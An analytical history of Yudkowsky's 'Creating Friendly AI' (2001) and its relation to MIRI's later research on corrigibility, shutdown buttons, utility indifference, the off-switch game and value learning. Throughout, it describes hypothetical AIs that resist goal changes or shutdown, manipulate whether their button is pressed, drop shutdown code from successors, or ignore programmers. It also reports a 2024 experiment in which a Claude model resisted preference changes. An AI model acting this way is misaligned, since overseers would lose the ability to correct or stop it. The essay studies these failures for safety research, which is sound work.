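# The influence of Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI" on MIRI and AI alignment research

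## The 2001 document and the spread of the term "Friendly AI"

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is a near-book-length plan for an artificial intelligence that would reliably benefit people and not harm them. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit Yudkowsky had founded the year before with Brian and Sabine Atkins, published it on 15 June 2001. The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It was among the first organisations to work on what researchers now call AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.

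Some ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* reappear in that later research, such as an AI that treats its own goals as possibly mistaken, or one that learns what people value instead of being given a list. This similarity does not establish that the later work descends from the document, because people can reach the same idea separately, and Yudkowsky later rejected much of the design. The name "Friendly AI" is easier to trace than the ideas, because a coined phrase can be found in dated texts.

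### A manual for building a seed AI

Yudkowsky was 21 when version 1.0 came out, and he meant to build the machine it describes. In January 2000 he had published *The Plan to Singularity*, a programme for bringing about the Singularity, his word for the moment when smarter-than-human minds come into existence. His target date was 2010, though he thought 2005 would be better. He marked much of the plan obsolete once the Singularity Institute existed, but he kept its aim. In a notice carried in spring 2001 by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, he described the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching a "seed AI", an AI that can make itself more intelligent by understanding and rewriting its own code. The notice also mentions a plan to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. So he wrote *Creating Friendly AI* both as a specification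 for the institute's own machine and as an appeal to anyone who might build one first.

"Creating Friendly AI" began as one section of a longer text, "Coding a Transhuman AI". According to its version history, it grew from 187 kilobytes in January 2001 to 748 on 18 April, when Yudkowsky opened version 0.9 to comment from other transhumanists, and to 909 by mid-June. He split it off as a separate document in May. Version 1.0 carries endorsements from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the nanotechnology theorist K. Eric Drexler, which are evidence of early readers, though from a small and sympathetic circle.

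Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term referred to outward behaviour, not human feelings of friendship, and he wanted that behaviour to last however intelligent the system became.

The last requirement shaped the design most. Yudkowsky thought the most likely future was that a single seed AI would improve itself very quickly, master nanotechnology and gain, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He also argued that a designer should plan for the hard case whether or not it is likely, just as an engineer builds a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic. For Friendly AI, this meant assuming that the AI reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours, that nobody can shut down a flawed first version, and that the programmers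 have made "fundamental philosophical errors".

### Supergoals, subgoals and the programmer's mistakes

Yudkowsky distinguished between two kinds of goal, which helps explain why errors worried him so much. The AI pursues a supergoal for its own sake, and a subgoal because it predicts that achieving it will serve a supergoal. For example, opening the car door is a subgoal of getting into the car, which is a subgoal of driving to work.

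In "Creating Friendly AI", a subgoal gets its value from the goal it serves, and Yudkowsky gives a numerical example. Suppose taking action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not taking it has a desirability of 8.94, a difference of 14.81. If event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, E's value is 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the goal that A serves then loses some of its value, so that A's desirability drops to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06 and E's value falls to 8.35 without anyone having to edit it.

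An AI can correct its subgoals as it learns about the world. If it wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet, it will set the sponge on fire, but it will stop when it finds out about water. If the AI wants something for its own sake, however, and regards that supergoal as correct by definition, no discovery about the world will give it a reason to change that goal. Any mistake the programmers made in the supergoal will therefore remain.

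Yudkowsky's central claim is therefore that anyone who argues that Friendly AI is feasible must first show that the design can recover from programmer error, which he called "nearly certain". He had little patience with lists of rules for AIs to obey. He called getting the AI to decide a particular case correctly a problem of content, and making it able to learn such things a problem of acquisition. He thought AI researchers would have to solve similar problems anyway. He considered the problem of structure unique to Friendly AI, by which he meant building a system that *wants* to learn what Friendliness is. With good enough structure, even a teacher working on gut instinct might end up with the right AI, though Yudkowsky stressed the "might".

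Yudkowsky defined a structurally Friendly system as one that can overcome mistakes in its supergoals, in the organisation of its goal system and in the philosophy behind it, so that rival programming teams would all arrive at the same AI. He conceded that the system needs some correct content to start from. It is hard to say how much is enough, and a programmer who gets that initial content wrong has no obvious way of knowing it.

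Yudkowsky discussed one of the sceptics' stock examples of a goal gone wrong, in which an AI tries to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and converts the whole Solar System into computing hardware to do it. He replied that the story alarms people because everyone who hears it, including the sceptic, can tell that this is unfriendly behaviour. People have some machinery in their heads for making that judgment, and if an AI could fully understand that machinery, there might be no need to settle for a crippled or closely confined system. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open the structural problem of how to make the AI care about the judgment as well as understand it.

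### Four versions of one conversation

In an interlude titled "Why Structure Matters", Yudkowsky illustrated his point by showing how the same conversation would go with four different AI designs. A Friendship programmer tells the AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI takes this as an instruction to transform the universe into copies of the programmer.

In the first design, the supergoal is fixed. The programmer protests that this is not what "love" meant and asks the AI to revise its goals. The AI refuses because its goal is to make copies, and revising that goal would result in fewer of them. The refusal involves no malice or error in reasoning. MIRI researchers took up the same difficulty in 2015 under the name corrigibility.

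The second design applies the obvious fix, which is to add a higher goal above the first. The AI now infers that its real supergoal must be the programmer's satisfaction with its goal system. It drops the copying plan because copying no longer serves its supergoal. Then it proposes to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction and to convert whole galaxies into satisfied brain matter. When the programmer objects again, the AI agrees that the objection is sincere but points out that it will vanish after the rewiring. The AI still has a fixed goal, only one level higher than before.

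Yudkowsky's third design added what he called causal validity semantics, under which the AI checks whether the process that gave it its goals went wrong. It treats the programmer's words as evidence of what a sane programmer wants. If the programmer takes something back, that probably reflects better information, so the AI willingly accepts the correction. In Yudkowsky's example, however, the AI has already transformed the American Midwest during the conversation.

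The fourth AI pauses before acting. It has better "external reference semantics", meaning that it treats its supergoals as uncertain guesses about something outside itself. It also has ethical injunctions, which are rules of caution that apply even when they seem pointless, like always leaving for the airport half an hour early. And it has been through several "wisdom tournaments", simulations that show an AI what it would have done if it had been stupider or more biased. It still thinks that copying the programmer is probably the right goal. But it has been wrong about goals before, and a ten-second delay does much less harm than obliterating the Midwest by mistake, so it asks the programmer, who says no.

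The dialogue is a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky wrote both parts. It shows which failures he could foresee, but it does not test whether the remedies work. The fourth design also adds several things at once, so a reader cannot tell which of them saves the Midwest. The dialogue is valuable for its first two failures, where anyone can check the steps that lead from the AI's goals to its conduct.

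### Who named it, and when

The idea of a benevolent machine ruler is much older than 2001. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, a history of the concept on the discussion site LessWrong, pointed to a 1953 story by Stanisław Lem in which the people of a planet entrust their fate to a machine more intelligent than they are and try to make it safe with axioms. Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI" himself, also before the 2001 document.

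The term "Friendly AI" is older than the 2001 document, but it is not certain by how much. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the institute's mission at its founding on 27 July 2000 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". That wording comes from the institute's tax return for 2000, and it could date from 2001 because charities file their returns after the year is over.

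Mailing-list messages provide firmer dates. In early September 2000, members of the Extropians list, a transhumanist forum, were arguing in a thread titled "Why would AI want to be friendly?" On 6 September, in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Yudkowsky (2000) complained that nobody else was distinguishing supergoals from subgoals, so he was already using those terms nine months before version 1.0. By 30 September, Yudkowsky (2000) had turned the everyday adjective in the thread's title into a technical term, with a capital F and an opposite, "unFriendly". He formatted the passage as a quotation, so it may come from an earlier text. The full phrase appears on 24 October in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, where Yudkowsky (2000) mentioned a "not-yet-published" section called "Friendly AI" and a talk he had given at a Foresight Institute gathering.

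According to a second-hand report in that October message, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had worried about an AI that wipes out humanity so that nobody can interrupt its work on the Goldbach conjecture, another old problem in mathematics. Yudkowsky thought that Minsky had not got very far. Still, a later writer who feared such a machine need not have got the fear from Yudkowsky.

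He had recently come to the problem himself. In *Re: AI safeguards*, a reply to a list member on 6 November, Yudkowsky (2000) admitted he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. By then he was working on the section that grew into the 2001 document.

The word met resistance from the start. Eugene Leitl (2000) asked Yudkowsky in the September thread to stop using "Friendly" because "it means different things to different people". Yudkowsky's 2001 definition reads like an attempt to address that complaint, but did not end it. Years later, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* still found the term inconsistent, and quoted the 2001 definition as a case where Yudkowsky seemed to mean safe AI in general.

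In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky defined the existing term "Friendly AI" and gave it a long technical treatment. This was a real contribution, but a different one from spreading the term.

### How the name spread

Much of the term's spread happened without the document. Wikipedia's article *Friendly artificial intelligence* was created on 28 October 2003, about six months before its article on the institute. Yudkowsky also kept using the term, presenting *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as an update to one part of "Friendly AI theory". *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.

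Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" brought the term to a wider academic readership. He wrote it in 2005 for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited and Oxford University Press published in 2008. In it he defined Friendly AI again for readers who had never heard of the institute. He also divided failures to achieve it into technical failure, where the AI does not work as its builders expect, and philosophical failure, where they set out to build the wrong thing. The chapter keeps his 2001 concern with human error but does not depend on the earlier document's technical framework.

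Later writers mostly learned the term from the chapter. Timelines records the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in December 2009, as the first to mention Friendly AI and to cite Yudkowsky. This is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, the standard one in the field, and no other mention did as much to make the term respectable. The passage, which Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* reproduces in a version from about 2014, credits "Yudkowsky (2008)" with the view that designers should build friendliness in from the start while recognising that their own designs may be flawed. Russell and Norvig then restate the task as one of mechanism design: finding checks and balances, and utility functions that stay friendly as the system changes. (A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high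 as possible on average.)

The point about flawed designs is the central claim of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky wrote both that document and the chapter, so the idea presumably passed from one to the other and then into the textbook. However, Russell and Norvig cited only the chapter and described it in their own terms. Nothing in the passage suggests that they had used the 2001 design.

By 2014 the document had largely disappeared from public accounts of Friendly AI. None of the sixteen notes in the Wikipedia article of that period cites *Creating Friendly AI*, and the article's reading list describes the 2008 chapter as "introducing the term". The term was about eight years older than the chapter, but the mistake is understandable if most people first saw it there. A writer who uses "Friendly AI" with a capital F has almost certainly encountered Yudkowsky's vocabulary, perhaps indirectly,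 but may never have read the 2001 document.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

MIRI gradually stopped using the term "Friendly AI". Its mission statements, which Timelines lists from the institute's tax returns, included "Friendly" through 2009. The statement for 2010 to 2012 used "safe" instead, and its 2013 replacement gave the aim as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". MIRI kept using the older term in its work for longer. In December 2011 its new director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced a website called Friendly-AI.com, and when MIRI turned from public outreach towards mathematics in 2013, its subject was still Friendly AI research.

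The change is clear in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, the technical agenda that Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote for MIRI at the end of 2014. They used "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. This is close to what Yudkowsky had meant by "Friendly", but without the suggestion of a pleasant personality.

Soares and Fallenstein divided the work differently, though. One group of problems concerned how to build agents whose reasoning and decisions people could rely on. Another concerned error tolerance: they expected that an AI with faulty goals would by default have reason to stop its makers from changing those goals, and they wanted a way to design agents without that incentive. They treated value specification separately and focused mainly on value learning, which meant finding out how a system could infer from examples what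 people care about and notice where the examples leave the intended goal ambiguous.

In 2001 Yudkowsky hoped that a single piece of architecture would lead an AI both to learn the right goals and to accept correction. An AI that is unsure of its supergoals has a reason to learn more about them and, for the same reason, to let its programmers correct it. The fourth AI in his dialogue does both when it stops to ask. Treating these as separate problems means doubting that one follows from the other. That doubt seems sound, because programmers can also make mistakes in the part of the system that does the learning, and an AI that confidently learns the wrong goals will see no reason to accept correction.

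In the agenda, MIRI dropped the term "Friendly AI" but kept the concern about human error, so the term's decline after 2014 is poor evidence that the ideas from 2001 had been abandoned. This is not evidence that the 2001 document itself shaped the agenda, though. Soares and Fallenstein worked with Yudkowsky at the institute he had co-founded, and could have absorbed the concern from him in conversation or from anything he had written since.

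In 2025 and 2026 the phrase seems to survive mainly as a historical label. Wikipedia keeps its article under the old title, but the opening now uses newer vocabulary and includes AI that would "at least align with human interests". The text of LessWrong's reference page, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, dates largely from 2014. According to a note at the top, the page is badly out of date, current research no longer uses the term, and "AI alignment" replaced it from around 2015. The note adds that the meaning of the new term is also much debated.

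## Accepting correction: the 2001 argument and MIRI's work on corrigibility

MIRI remained concerned with programmer error after it dropped the term "Friendly AI". Tracing one argument, about why an AI would stop its programmers from changing its goals, helps show whether that concern links the 2001 document to later research. Yudkowsky made the argument in 2001 and proposed a remedy. In 2015, he and three co-authors made much the same argument but rejected the remedy.

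### Three goals against two

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI with three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, whose programmers decide to remove G3. The AI predicts that if it blocks the change, its future self will pursue and fulfil all three goals, and that if it allows the change, its future self will pursue and fulfil only G1 and G2. It judges both futures by its current goals, so it blocks the change.

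The AI has no such reason to protect a subgoal, because it wants the subgoal only for what it leads to. It can even approve in advance of a rule to drop a subgoal if evidence against it turns up, because it expects such evidence only where the subgoal really is useless. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its supergoals the same way, which it can do only if it is able to think of them as mistaken.

Yudkowsky proposed external reference semantics so that an AI could accept correction. An AI that aims at whatever its internal entry for "Friendliness" happens to contain can succeed by rewriting the entry to something easier. If it aims instead at the entry's present contents, such as fulfilling people's requests, it won't cheat in this way, but it will resist its programmers' improvements as firmly as any tampering. Yudkowsky's preferred AI aims at something outside itself and treats the present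 contents as an approximation to it.

The AI then treats what the programmers say as evidence. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI is 90% sure that some action X is Friendly, and it assumes that programmers rarely mislabel things but often say nothing. Hearing "X is unFriendly" raises its probability that X is unFriendly from 10% to 99.9%. Silence raises its probability that X is Friendly from 90% to about 95%, since programmers are more likely to speak up about something bad. The programmers' statement can overturn the AI's confident belief only because the AI already believes that they know what Friendliness is.

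An uncertain AI also has a reason to keep hearing from its programmers. In Yudkowsky's example, a plan has a 90% chance of meeting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, so the plan has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of actually being Friendly. In most decisions, doubt about the description makes no difference because it lowers every option's score equally. It matters when an option would cut the AI off from further information. An AI that can still learn whether its description is wrong should expect to do better than one that can't, even if it has no idea what it will learn.

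So the AI accepts correction because it is uncertain about its goals. Yudkowsky warned against simply adding "let the programmers make alterations" as a higher goal, a shortcut he called "adversarial and exploitative and failure-prone".

Yudkowsky also didn't think that attaching probabilities to goals was enough. Unless the designers are very careful, he wrote, the "so-called 'supergoals'" will turn into proxies for whatever events or signals adjust them. An AI whose goals shift when a programmer types approval may end up pursuing typed approval, and that goal would again be correct by definition. Such a system is equivalent to one with several fixed goals whose varying strengths are mislabeled as probabilities. He explained the difference between this and real external reference mostly by describing how each AI would behave. He had no formula for it, and much of the later dispute is about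 whether anyone can find one.

The AI's trust in its programmers also had limits. If it concluded from studying human nature that there was at least a 0.2% chance they were badly self-deceived, it could not be more than 99.8% confident in anything they told it. If it caught them deliberately lying about something basic, it might stop trusting nearly everything they had taught it, and Yudkowsky allowed that it could be right to break free of their control.

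### A button and two utility functions

*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, restated the problem in terms of utility functions. The paper called an AI corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". Such an AI must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must keep itself correctable as it rewrites its code or builds other AIs.

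They then studied one small piece of this, an AI with a shutdown button. The programmers have a normal utility function, call it N, which is a first and possibly faulty attempt at writing down what they want. They also have a shutdown function, S, which rewards switching off safely. The task is to combine the two so that:

1. The AI shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
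3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It has an incentive to build subsystems and successors only insofar as they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues N.

The obvious combination uses N until the button is pressed and S afterwards. It fails because the AI can compare how much utility it expects from each. If shutdown would give it too little utility, the AI will put effort into keeping people from pressing the button. If shutdown would give it too much, the AI will try to get itself switched off, perhaps by deliberately doing harm to alarm its programmers.

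Armstrong had already suggested a way to balance the two, known as utility indifference. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material, credits Armstrong with the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the AI receives N if nobody presses the button and S + f if somebody does, where

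f = (expected N if the button is not pressed) − (expected S if the button is pressed)

and the AI works out f separately for each action it considers. Suppose an action would earn 100 units of N on average with the button unpressed and 3 units of S with it pressed. Then f is 97, and the AI expects 100 either way. It won't sacrifice any N to make a press more or less likely. It will also shut down when the press comes, because by then f is the same for every remaining option.

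The same cancellation makes the AI fail the fourth condition. Suppose the AI is writing software for heavy machinery, and leaving out the shutdown code would save a little effort. Expected N would rise to 101, but expected S would fall to −50 because the machines would keep running after the button was pressed. Since f would rise to 151, the AI expects 101 whether or not the button is pressed, so it leaves the code out. Soares and colleagues proved that no loss in S can outweigh any gain in N, however small.

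The other, stranger failure is that the AI has a reason to get its button pressed after bad news. Its total always equals the N it expects on the assumption that nobody presses the button, so it acts as if nobody ever will. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 units if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An AI that just watches expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the formula gives 10. So it builds the arm, even though this leaves the coin's odds unchanged and only gets the AI switched off on tails. An AI that couldn't reach its own button might instead commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that people would press it.

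Later patches had similar problems. One has the AI act as though the button has a fixed 25% chance of being pressed. In an example on Arbital, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. This AI would commit to pressing the button if the asteroid struck, and act as though that had cut the chance of an impact to 25%.

### What the two texts share

*Corrigibility* opens with a general form of the G3 example. An agent maximising some function U uses U to judge any proposed replacement for it. The replacement scores badly, so the agent resists the change, even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it the replacement function.

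Soares and colleagues also shared Yudkowsky's dislike of relying on restraints to control an AI. They considered adding penalties for deception, but objected that the AI would then search for ways of misleading people that the penalties didn't cover. They compared this to installing a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread. In 2001 Yudkowsky had complained about "absolutist, adversarial theories of AI" that depend on unbreakable prohibitions. He wanted an AI with no motive to resist, and so did Soares and colleagues, whose 2015 paper describes the ideal as a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed".

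"Creating Friendly AI" and "Corrigibility" differ on the remedy. Soares and colleagues considered the suggestion of making an agent uncertain about its utility function, and argued that it would still resist any correction to the rule it uses to resolve that uncertainty. In their example, an AI is told to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and its programmers assume they can always express dissatisfaction if something goes wrong. The AI would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. Yudkowsky warned about a similar proxy failure in 2001, but he thought then that a good enough design could avoid it.

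Soares and colleagues instead tried something that looks rather like the shortcut Yudkowsky had rejected. A utility function that changes when the programmers press a button is a hand-written goal of accepting their alterations, and it predictably gave the AI reasons to manipulate whether the button was pressed. The two texts also differ on when the AI should defer to its programmers. Yudkowsky's 2001 AI defers as long as it has grounds to think they know better, whereas the definition of corrigibility makes no exception for programmers the AI no longer trusts.

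*Corrigibility* has eight references, and *Creating Friendly AI* is not among them. For the claim that agents tend to protect their goals, the paper cites Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, a 2012 article by Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, presented corrigibility as "a new problem area in Friendly AI research". The two texts therefore share an author and a research programme. Yudkowsky is unlikely to have forgotten an argument he had worked out at such length, and it probably reached the paper partly through him. It is much less clear that *Creating Friendly AI* itself influenced the paper, because his co-authors could have learned the argument from him or from Omohundro without reading the document. However, the short reference list of a workshop paper is weak evidence that they hadn't read it.

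### Does uncertainty make an AI defer?

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, soon revived the idea that MIRI had turned down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a human. The robot's objective is to maximise value for the human, but it is uncertain what the human values. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

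Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. Waiting is worth 9 on average, because a rational human will allow the good plan and stop the bad one. The robot therefore gains 2 by leaving its switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

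Waiting helps the robot only if the human's choice carries information. If the human presses the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth only 3.5, and the robot does better to disable the switch. The incentive to wait also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident in its plan. At 99% confidence, waiting for a perfect human gains just 0.2, and a human who wrongly stops one good plan in twenty would turn that gain into a loss. A robot that is completely certain will wait only for a perfectly rational human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't think this was always bad, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

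*Creating Friendly AI* states the same idea informally. In one example, an AI has a 90% chance of picking the right goal if it asks the programmers and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The Berkeley group supplied a model, a proof, and an account of when the incentive disappears. They presented their game as an alternative to the formulation of Soares and colleagues, and their theorem as a close analogue of the standard decision theory result that free information never lowers expected value. Anyone who starts from that result can arrive at the off-switch game without the 2001 document, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the document influenced the game.

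MIRI's side replied that the robot's uncertainty has to cover the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017), which MIRI funded, gives a simple counterexample. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the Berkeley group's general framework for robots that serve a human whose goals they don't know. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1, while a risky one is worth either 2 or −50 with equal chances, depending on what the human values. One AI in ten has a sign error in its code that turns the −50 into +54. A faulty AI is still unsure what the human values, but it thinks the risky action is worth at least 2 either way, so no instruction, including one to shut down, can change its choice. The −50 outcome occurs 5% of the time and lowers the average score by 2.5. The AI can never gain more than 2, so the human would be better off not playing.

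Hard-coding the AI to obey the shutdown command makes the game work again and gives the human an average of 0.9, until the AI finds a way around the states in which the command works. Carey concluded that it would be better to depend on one small, verified piece of code than on getting every assumption in the AI's model right. As an engineering priority, this seems right to me only if the code still works when the AI tries to avoid it, and Carey's later examples give reason to doubt that.

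Yudkowsky's objection goes further, because it doesn't depend on a bug. In *Problem of fully updated deference*, written for Arbital around 2017, he considered an AI that is unsure of its true goal but believes that people's behaviour reveals it. Although this AI might see some value in letting people switch it off, it would usually do better to study them until it has learned all it can, and then pursue the goal itself. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off now. Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help, because an AI that can never find out whether it should make paperclips or staples may fill half the universe with each.

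None of this does much harm if the AI's learning rule eventually leads to the right values. But if the rule is wrong, which is when people most need the switch, the AI will protect the rule just as the AI of 2001 protected G3. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour and is uncertain only about what that colour is.

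The objection also applies to the 2001 argument. There, the AI keeps listening because it may be missing 10% of what Friendliness is, so it has no reason to listen once that gap is filled. Yet MIRI's circle never gave up the aim. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* calls for an AI that sees itself as unfinished and possibly misdesigned, and is glad that someone outside it wants to correct its mistakes. This is close to external reference semantics. The article adds that ordinary uncertainty won't produce such an AI, because a sufficiently advanced one might take its programmers apart to learn what they know and then ignore them. It calls for a sense of possible error that the AI can't average away, and acknowledges that this is hard to formalise.

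### Later results and MIRI's pessimism

The first half of the 2001 argument, the incentive to resist correction, has held up better than the remedy. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems that don't require the agent to maximise expected utility. The first is, roughly, that an agent which prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one which prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. The second suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference. For example, if an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer, it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one.

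The third theorem concerns patience. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today may also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. Thornley did not model an agent that treats a press of the shutdown button as evidence about its own goals, so the theorems don't test Yudkowsky's remedy. Thornley suggests looking at agents whose preferences have gaps, meaning that they don't rank every pair of outcomes.

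*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), looks back on MIRI's attempts at corrigibility. It regrets the name "shutdown problem" and suggests "preference-learning problem" instead, since the real question was how an AI could take in one more piece of information about what to want. It lists three ways this could go wrong: the AI could remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences, manipulate people into giving it preferences that are easy to satisfy, or work out where the learning will end and ignore anyone who says the process is mistaken. *Creating Friendly AI* has clear versions of the first two, in the G3 example and the warning about proxies, and the third is the deference problem.

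This matches more closely than the 2015 paper does, and it comes from a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, but the supplement does not mention the 2001 document. It describes resistance to goal changes as something that "clued-in people in the 2000s" already expected and that a science fiction writer might have thought of in the 1940s.

The larger change is in Yudkowsky's outlook. In 2001 he thought that an AI that reasoned well about uncertain goals would welcome correction. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, reprints parts of the supplement and includes a passage that calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because the same thinking that gets an AI around practical obstacles will also get it around a programmer's safeguards. The post also quotes an earlier draft, which gave the intuitions MIRI gained from this work as the real reason for its strong confidence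 that the problem is hard.

Some commenters on the post were not persuaded. The supplement says MIRI's reasoning predicted the result of a 2024 experiment, in which Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences changed. One commenter answered that later work had found equally capable models that didn't behave this way. Another questioned using expected utility theory at all, because it implies that intelligent people update only their beliefs on evidence, when in experience they also update what they want. If that is right, MIRI's failures with utility functions are weaker evidence about other designs, including the one Yudkowsky sketched in 2001.

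In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MIRI researcher Max Harms proposed training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal. Most earlier schemes gave the AI a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and also tried to make it correctable, but the useful goal still gave it reasons to resist correction. Yudkowsky's 2001 design instead made Friendliness the goal and treated acceptance of correction as a consequence of it.

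## Choosing an AI's values: from the 2001 design to Bostrom and value learning

An AI that accepts correction still depends on its programmers to correct it in the right direction. In the 2001 design, the AI treats their statements as evidence about Friendliness, so it will eventually investigate the source of their knowledge. Yudkowsky proposed that it learn the causes of their moral judgments and correct any mistakes it finds in those causes.

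### Learning reasons as well as conclusions

Yudkowsky starts with a traffic-control AI whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, to get each vehicle to its destination at 40 miles per hour. Before they can give the instruction for vehicle 4,145, a falling refrigerator hits them all. Suppose the AI assigns a 10% chance that the right answer existed before anyone announced it, and a 10% chance that the programmers would have said 40. It then has a reason, with a weight of 1%, to send the vehicle off at 40, and it will do so if it has no reason to do anything else. Yudkowsky thought almost any AI would form expectations like these unless its programmers deliberately prevented it.

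Yudkowsky called the causes behind people's moral judgments "shapers". A shaper can be a principle, such as moral equality, or a habit of mind, such as demanding that anyone singled out for special treatment have some attribute that justifies it. Shapers also affect one another. For example, people who notice that a moral idea spread by appealing to hatred and fear will usually trust it less.

Under shaper/anchor semantics, the programmers give the AI these causes along with their conclusions, so that it can predict how they would answer new questions and correct their bad answers. An anchor marks a judgment whose causes they can't fully state. If they call something wrong but give a poor argument for it, the AI keeps the judgment when the argument fails, assumes there may be a better reason, and looks for it.

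One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how the AI could correct a moral mistake. A programmer says that requests from people whose surnames end in "p" should count half as much as anyone else's. When the AI asks why, she says she would be unhappy otherwise, but her unhappiness isn't a strong enough reason to override moral equality. She then says that these people are responsible for 90% of all mime performances and deserve what they get.

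The AI can now separate the programmer's judgment into a factual claim about mime and a shaper, the principle that special treatment needs a special attribute. It checks the claim, finds that it is false, and replaces it with the true one. It then reasons forward again from the same shaper. These people have no special attribute, so by the programmer's own standards their requests count in full, contrary to what she told the AI.

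The correction works because the prejudice rests on a claim that the AI can check. If the figure were true, the AI would still have to decide whether performing mime is a reason to discount a person's wishes, which no statistic can settle. Yudkowsky would have had the AI use its other shapers to judge the suspect one. He was relying on the AI to start with enough decent morality to disapprove of rationalisation, and with no urge of its own to rationalise. He also warned that shapers require high intelligence, and that what an AI had learned about them might still be "basically useless" when it first became able to improve itself very quickly.

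### One Friendly AI from many programmers

Shapers help an AI repair its moral conclusions, but the programmers might also have made mistakes in the idea of shapers or in the design of the whole goal system. Causal validity semantics was meant to cover those mistakes. The AI regards itself as the result of people trying to build something, and treats whatever distorted their intention along the way as an error, like a stray "q" in the word "friendly". If the programmers came to regret giving the AI causal validity semantics, it would ideally agree and rewrite itself to remove the semantics.

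This rests on a rule that Yudkowsky thought people apply by instinct: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." But anyone who traces the causes back far enough reaches a time before life, when nothing was valid. Yudkowsky replied that the rule, applied strictly, destroys every value, including any reason for applying it. He proposed instead that the AI should judge each part of its philosophy, and its own history, by the whole. He admitted he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

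This process was supposed to lead different programming teams to the same AI. Yudkowsky observed that when people are repeatedly asked "Why?", they fall back on reasons that anyone might accept. An AI that learns those deeper reasons should have a less personal philosophy than its teacher. Two AIs taught by different people would therefore be more alike in philosophy than their teachers were, and if both teachers had also asked for a result that didn't depend on who taught the AI, the AIs would "quite probably" be identical.

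The final standard was human nature. Yudkowsky imagined superimposing the traits that all people share, leaving out each person's particular beliefs. Selfish desires would largely cancel because they point in different directions, while altruistic ones would reinforce each other. Where people disagreed about basic fairness, the majority would decide.

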